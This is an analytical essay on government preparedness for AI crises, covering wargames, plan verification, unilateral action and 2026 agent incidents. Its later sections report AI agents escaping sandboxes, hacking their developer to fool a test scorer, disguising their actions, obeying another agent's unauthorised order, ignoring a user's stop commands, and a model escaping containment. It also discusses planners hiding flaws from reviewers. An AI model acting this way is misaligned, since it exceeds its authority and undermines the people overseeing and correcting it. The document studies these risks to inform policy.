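RAND uses crisis exercises to try to find out what officials would do when a warning sign appeared. Girven, who works on the programme, reports that it ran 52 exercises in its first year or so, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. In a typical exercise, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers. They get a briefing on a crisis, recommend a response, and then learn that the situation has changed.

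*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario with 50 players in all, including current and former officials. The players first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and public utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through the world's computer systems and had begun taking over factories.

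In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should prepare to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the cause was a rogue AI, the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A government that wrongly blamed China could therefore lose time and might also alienate the country whose help it needed.

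Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. This is a reason to doubt that a government would wait calmly for better evidence. The players did find some "no-regret" options that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and cutting off data centres that attackers might have taken over.

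By the time the players knew the cause, the agents had spread so far that many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted ways to shut down particular machines, backups for essential services, and communications that the AI couldn't compromise. They also wanted a private line to China and a written plan, both in place before the crisis. As far as they could tell, the United States had not thought through such a plan or built the means to carry it out.

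In another scenario, the players had trouble agreeing on what the sign meant. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the scenario, China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then an American company says it has crossed that threshold and asks for government support. Players had to judge whether such technical claims were true, and how much time they thought they had depended partly on what they meant by AGI.

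Players who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. The same news could thus lead one group to race and the other to negotiate, so a signpost is of little use unless people agree beforehand on how they will respond to it.

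*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

A separate series of games covered a longer period. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, played over four years. The people who ran the games saw AI races make the simulated world less stable and concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

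None of this measures how often a real government would respond in time. RAND's designers chose the crises, and a two-hour exercise leaves out the months in which officials might notice smaller signs. Real officials would also have staff, intelligence agencies and outside experts. But the exercises suggest that noticing a sign is only part of the problem. Smith and colleagues think American policy on AGI is more likely to develop through crises than through laws passed in advance, which makes good preparation especially important.

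Waiting succeeds only if a sign appears before it is too late, officials read it correctly, and they act fast enough. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success given that the earlier ones succeed, s is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. When p is 50 per cent, that is just enough for a plan that starts with staged defence, but not for one that starts with gradual measures. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, s is about 73 per cent, which is enough for either plan when p is 50 per cent but for neither when p is 80 per cent.

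Preparation improves the last two steps. Governments could agree now on which abilities and failures would trigger a halt, test ways to verify that halt, and set up the communication line to China that RAND's players wanted. AI company employees asked for much the same thing in 2026 when they called for tools to slow research. These preparations are a small burden compared with a halt, and governments can make most of them openly.

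A company preparing a forcible act can't easily do that, because of the fear and racing that Critch describes. Its preparations make the hard world more likely while everyone watches for signs of it, so waiting is less safe than the calculation suggests.

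## Whether a drastic plan can be checked before it is carried out

A government that decides not to wait still needs to know whether its plan will work. With a gradual plan, it can find out as it goes. If inspectors try a new safety standard in ten data centres and it proves useless, they can write a better one.

The plan to put a monitoring device in every large data centre within three months is much harder to check. Nobody can rehearse it at full scale, because that would mean carrying it out. Its success also depends on how other people react. A trial in ten data centres run by allies wouldn't show what a rival army would do on learning that a foreign device could switch off its computers. And if a very capable AI drew up the plan, it may understand it much better than the people who have to judge it.

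### Testing the plan in a simulation

A simulation lets people test a plan without affecting the world, so Dalrymple's original design depended on one. Kolly and Segerie point out that the simulation would have to be accurate enough that a strategy with good results in it would also have good results in reality. They couldn't say how much of human civilisation and the living world it would need to include. People would also have to check it line by line, and by one researcher's count only three people in the world fully understood the mathematics behind it.

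Software that proves things about AI systems has improved quickly. The best methods could handle networks of about a hundred artificial neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But when Kolly and Segerie wrote, systems that learn by acting could be checked only in simple environments. A proof also covers only what happens inside the simulation. A proof that the monitoring devices never cut off a hospital's computers would be worthless if the simulation was wrong about which hospitals use which data centres.

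A capable planner can find such mistakes without looking for them, because a plan can score well either by being good or by relying on something the simulation gets wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an AI that, in a boat-racing game, learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race, because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

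Suppose a planner runs 10,000 plans through the simulation. Ten are excellent and get top marks, but the simulation also wrongly gives top marks to 1 per cent of the rest. A government that picks at random from the roughly 110 plans with top marks has about a 9 per cent chance of getting an excellent one, even though the simulation judges 99 per cent of the other plans correctly.

A second simulation would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. It would wrongly pass only about one of the 100 bad plans, so 10 of the 11 remaining plans would be good. But if both simulations rest on the same mistaken theory of how governments behave, the second may pass all 100 bad plans.

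### If nobody can verify the plan

Someone who is certain that the world is hard might still be right to veto an unverified plan. On the invented scores, the decisive act needs about a 31 per cent chance of working in a hard world to beat staged defence. A plan that nobody fully understands, from an AI whose aims nobody can confirm, could easily have a lower chance than that.

But nobody has verified that the gradual plan, a system of standards and treaties, will be enough either. Its success also depends on how rivals behave and how hard alignment is, and nobody can test it against superintelligent AI before such AI arrives. Evaluators who reject every plan they can't verify would have to reject the gradual plan too.

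Screeners can answer that the two plans differ in how people would discover a mistake. If a plan proceeds in small, monitored steps, as Drexler recommends, people can check each part before they depend on it, so they don't need to verify the whole plan at the start. Drexler also considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection.

Those who favour decisive action can reply that this works only if the mistakes are small and appear in time. Checking is often easier than inventing, as when a mathematician follows a proof she could never have found. Yudkowsky's argument against weak acts therefore goes too far in suggesting that a plan simple enough for people to check completely would be too weak because they would already have thought of it. But people cannot prove how a government would respond to a plan, such as whether North Korea would go to war over a closed data centre.

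The two sides could make progress by asking how many bad plans a review would catch. Suppose half of the planner's proposals for monitoring devices are sound, and a review passes 90 per cent of the sound ones. If the review also catches 80 per cent of the flawed ones, a proposal that passes has an 82 per cent chance of being sound. If the planner is good at hiding flaws and the review catches only 20 per cent of them, that chance falls to 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance before the review.

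With the scores used earlier and an even chance of a hard world, the devices need a 61 per cent chance of working to be a better choice than the gradual plan. Reviewers would therefore have to catch at least 43 per cent of the flawed proposals. They can estimate the share they catch by planting flaws and counting how many they find, though a more capable planner may hide flaws that they would never think to plant.

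People who favour decisive action can also choose plans that need less verification, such as a worldwide halt, which doesn't require an AI to design it. Governments already know how to count equipment and inspect buildings, and they could practise on a few sites. They would still have to guess how other countries would react, but they wouldn't have to trust an AI planner they don't understand.

### When several groups could act alone

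Even a careful review is little use if a group can go ahead with a plan that fails it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examine situations in which each of several groups could do something that affects everyone. They assume that every group wants to do good but may misjudge whether the act would help. If each relies on its own judgement, the most optimistic group determines whether the act happens.

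In 1859, for example, many people in Australia could have released wild rabbits, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. He thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If there are N groups, each has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be beneficial, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

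1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With twenty groups it is 88 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It can arise without anyone being selfish or unusually careless, since each group here is right nine times out of ten.

The same thing happens in reverse if any one group can block an act, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can with a resolution. The United States and China would have similar vetoes under MIRI's draft treaty. The table below assumes five groups, each with a 10 per cent chance of misjudging an act, whether it is harmful or needed.

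| Who decides | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a needed act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting does well on both counts because three of the five groups have to make the same mistake. This depends heavily on the groups judging independently. If all five consult the same simulation, and it has a 5 per cent chance of misleading them all, a majority will let a harmful act through about 6 per cent of the time. Requiring all five to agree only lowers the risk to about 5 per cent.

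Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among those able to act, but note that it may be skewed. A company that thought a forcible act was wrong would probably never have built the means to carry one out, so it would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues also consider including everyone the act would affect, which would be fairer but much harder to organise for a plan that depends on secrecy.

Blocking a needed act can be worse than carrying out a harmful one. In the table of five futures, an unnecessary decisive act loses up to 50 points, while following the gradual plan loses 80 in the hard world where the act works. If those are the only two possibilities and the chance that the act is needed exceeds 38 per cent, letting any one group act is better on average than requiring all five to agree. A majority vote is better than either rule. The calculation leaves out the fear and racing that Critch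 expects if groups prepare to act alone.

History gives some support for acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule against acting alone might not have made the past better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them, though they also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A stronger reply is that Ellsberg's leak couldn't have ended civilisation if he had been wrong, so it is weak evidence about a forcible act with superintelligent AI.

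*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in every group that acts alone, because a group that knows about the curse can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one model by Bostrom and colleagues, a group that is one of four able to act should do so only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in that estimate. But a group has to know roughly how many others could act to set this threshold, and AI companies don't publish their emergency plans.

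### What AI systems did with their instructions in 2026

A drastic plan that relies on AI can fail even if everyone approves it, because the AI may go beyond what they approved. The most detailed evidence comes from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The AI agents (models that take actions on their own) were supposed to work separately in closed environments, but they found ways to communicate and broke into OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's.

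METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed the scorer would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI says it made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

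Using software to judge an AI's proposals is worrying because a capable planner may put its effort into fooling the software instead of improving the plan. METR found that agents had disguised what they were doing in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The examples were small, but reviewers who rely on a planner's records have to be sure that the planner can't alter them.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One hesitated, then continued after another agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, told it to go ahead. Others refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. An AI in charge of thousands of others would therefore need a reliable way to check whether an order came from the people responsible or was made up by another AI.

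The difficulty of the test made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A request to prevent an AI catastrophe may also have no solution within the limits people set. An AI that can't find such a solution should say so and stop, and OpenAI says it is now training its models to do so.

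OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it gives its public products. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if OpenAI had switched it on for these tests. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest that ordinary precautions can greatly reduce the risk.

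They also show how easily people skip such precautions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, yet the leaders who handled a related incident in early July didn't understand what the agents were doing. Officials racing to install devices around the world in three months could miss something similar, since these leaders missed it during a test.

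Agents also exceed their authority in everyday work. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes 6,864 test runs with 24 combinations of AI models and supporting software. Agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6 per cent of runs with planted malicious instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports an overall rate of 19.2 per cent and adds that agents better at their tasks were no better at staying within their authority. The tests focus on situations that tempt agents to overstep, so the rate in normal use is probably lower.

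The people affected may not notice. In October, India's computer emergency team announced that AI models had reached live systems at Indian organisations while acting outside their assigned tasks. None of the organisations had detected this, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. The AI developers found the intrusions in their own records and reported them.

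If agents overstep in one task in 1,000, a large intervention with 1,000 independent tasks has a 63 per cent chance of at least one overstep. Most oversteps would be minor, but if a single serious one would make the plan fail permanently, the plan needs agents far more reliable than any that developers demonstrated in 2026.

This lowers the chance that an act run by AI would go as people intended, though it doesn't show that an AI would use a large intervention to seize power. That counts against a forcible act that depends on a superintelligent AI, but not against a halt that people run themselves.

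### Ways to let a bold plan through

A government could begin with a partial trial, such as fitting the monitoring devices in ten data centres whose owners volunteer and paying experts to attack them. This would find many technical flaws cheaply, but it can't establish that serious failures are very rare. If 300 independent trials all succeed, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the figure in Dalrymple's example, would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply to the full plan only if it operated under the same conditions as the trials.

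Another safeguard is to divide the plan into stages and stop after each one unless people agree to continue. Kolly and Segerie think being able to delete a strategy and start again is useful if the strategy has an ordinary fault, but less useful if the AI is misaligned. An AI whose goals favor continuing may hide the evidence that would make people stop.

An AI can be difficult to stop even when it doesn't intend to resist. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles, the agent began deleting them and ignored her messages to stop, so she had to run to her computer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed when an OpenAI model escaped its restrictions in September.

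OpenAI now has a central system that can halt any of its research models within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If the system breaks down, the models it controls can't run. This is a sensible design, but stopping a model within 35 seconds would have made little difference in the summer, when nobody realised for weeks that anything needed stopping.

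Stopping a plan partway also has to leave the world in a tolerable state. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that some banks now limit how long their agents can run and prepare to keep operating if they have to switch one off. If governments paused halfway through installing monitoring devices, they would still have some working devices. A group that stopped after destroying half of its rivals' chips would have made enemies of all its rivals, who would still have the other half running.

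Outside reviewers might notice what the planners have missed. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the evaluators will get access to some of OpenAI's unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

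METR's own investigation shows how hard the work is. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about the report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Reviewing a plan for the whole world would presumably take longer, but the plan to install the devices allows three months for everything.

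A screen could include an emergency exception for cases where there is no time for trials or a full review. Governments would state in advance what counts as an emergency, who may declare one, which measures the exception permits and when they expire. Without such an exception, officials who see a disaster coming must either obey a veto they think will be fatal or ignore the screen entirely.

People who want the power may declare a false emergency to get it. A leading AI company could claim that a rival was weeks away from building a dangerous AI and say that the evidence was too secret to share. Suppose that in a given year there is a 2 per cent chance of a real emergency that officials recognise, and a 10 per cent chance that they declare a false one. If a decisive act gains 80 points in a real emergency and loses 50 in a false one, an exception for emergencies gains an average of 1.6 points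 a year from real emergencies and loses 5 from false ones.

A narrower exception could do better. Suppose it permits only a thirty-day pause in large training runs, which gains 60 points in a real emergency and loses 5 in a false one. On average, the exception then gains 1.2 points a year from real emergencies and loses 0.5 from false ones. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its own research. It expects staff to pause the work if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false.

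Governments could further reduce the risk of abuse by letting one country start a pause but requiring a majority of the others to extend it. However, a narrow exception wouldn't allow a forcible act, so it would achieve nothing if a pause couldn't hold and only a forcible act would work.
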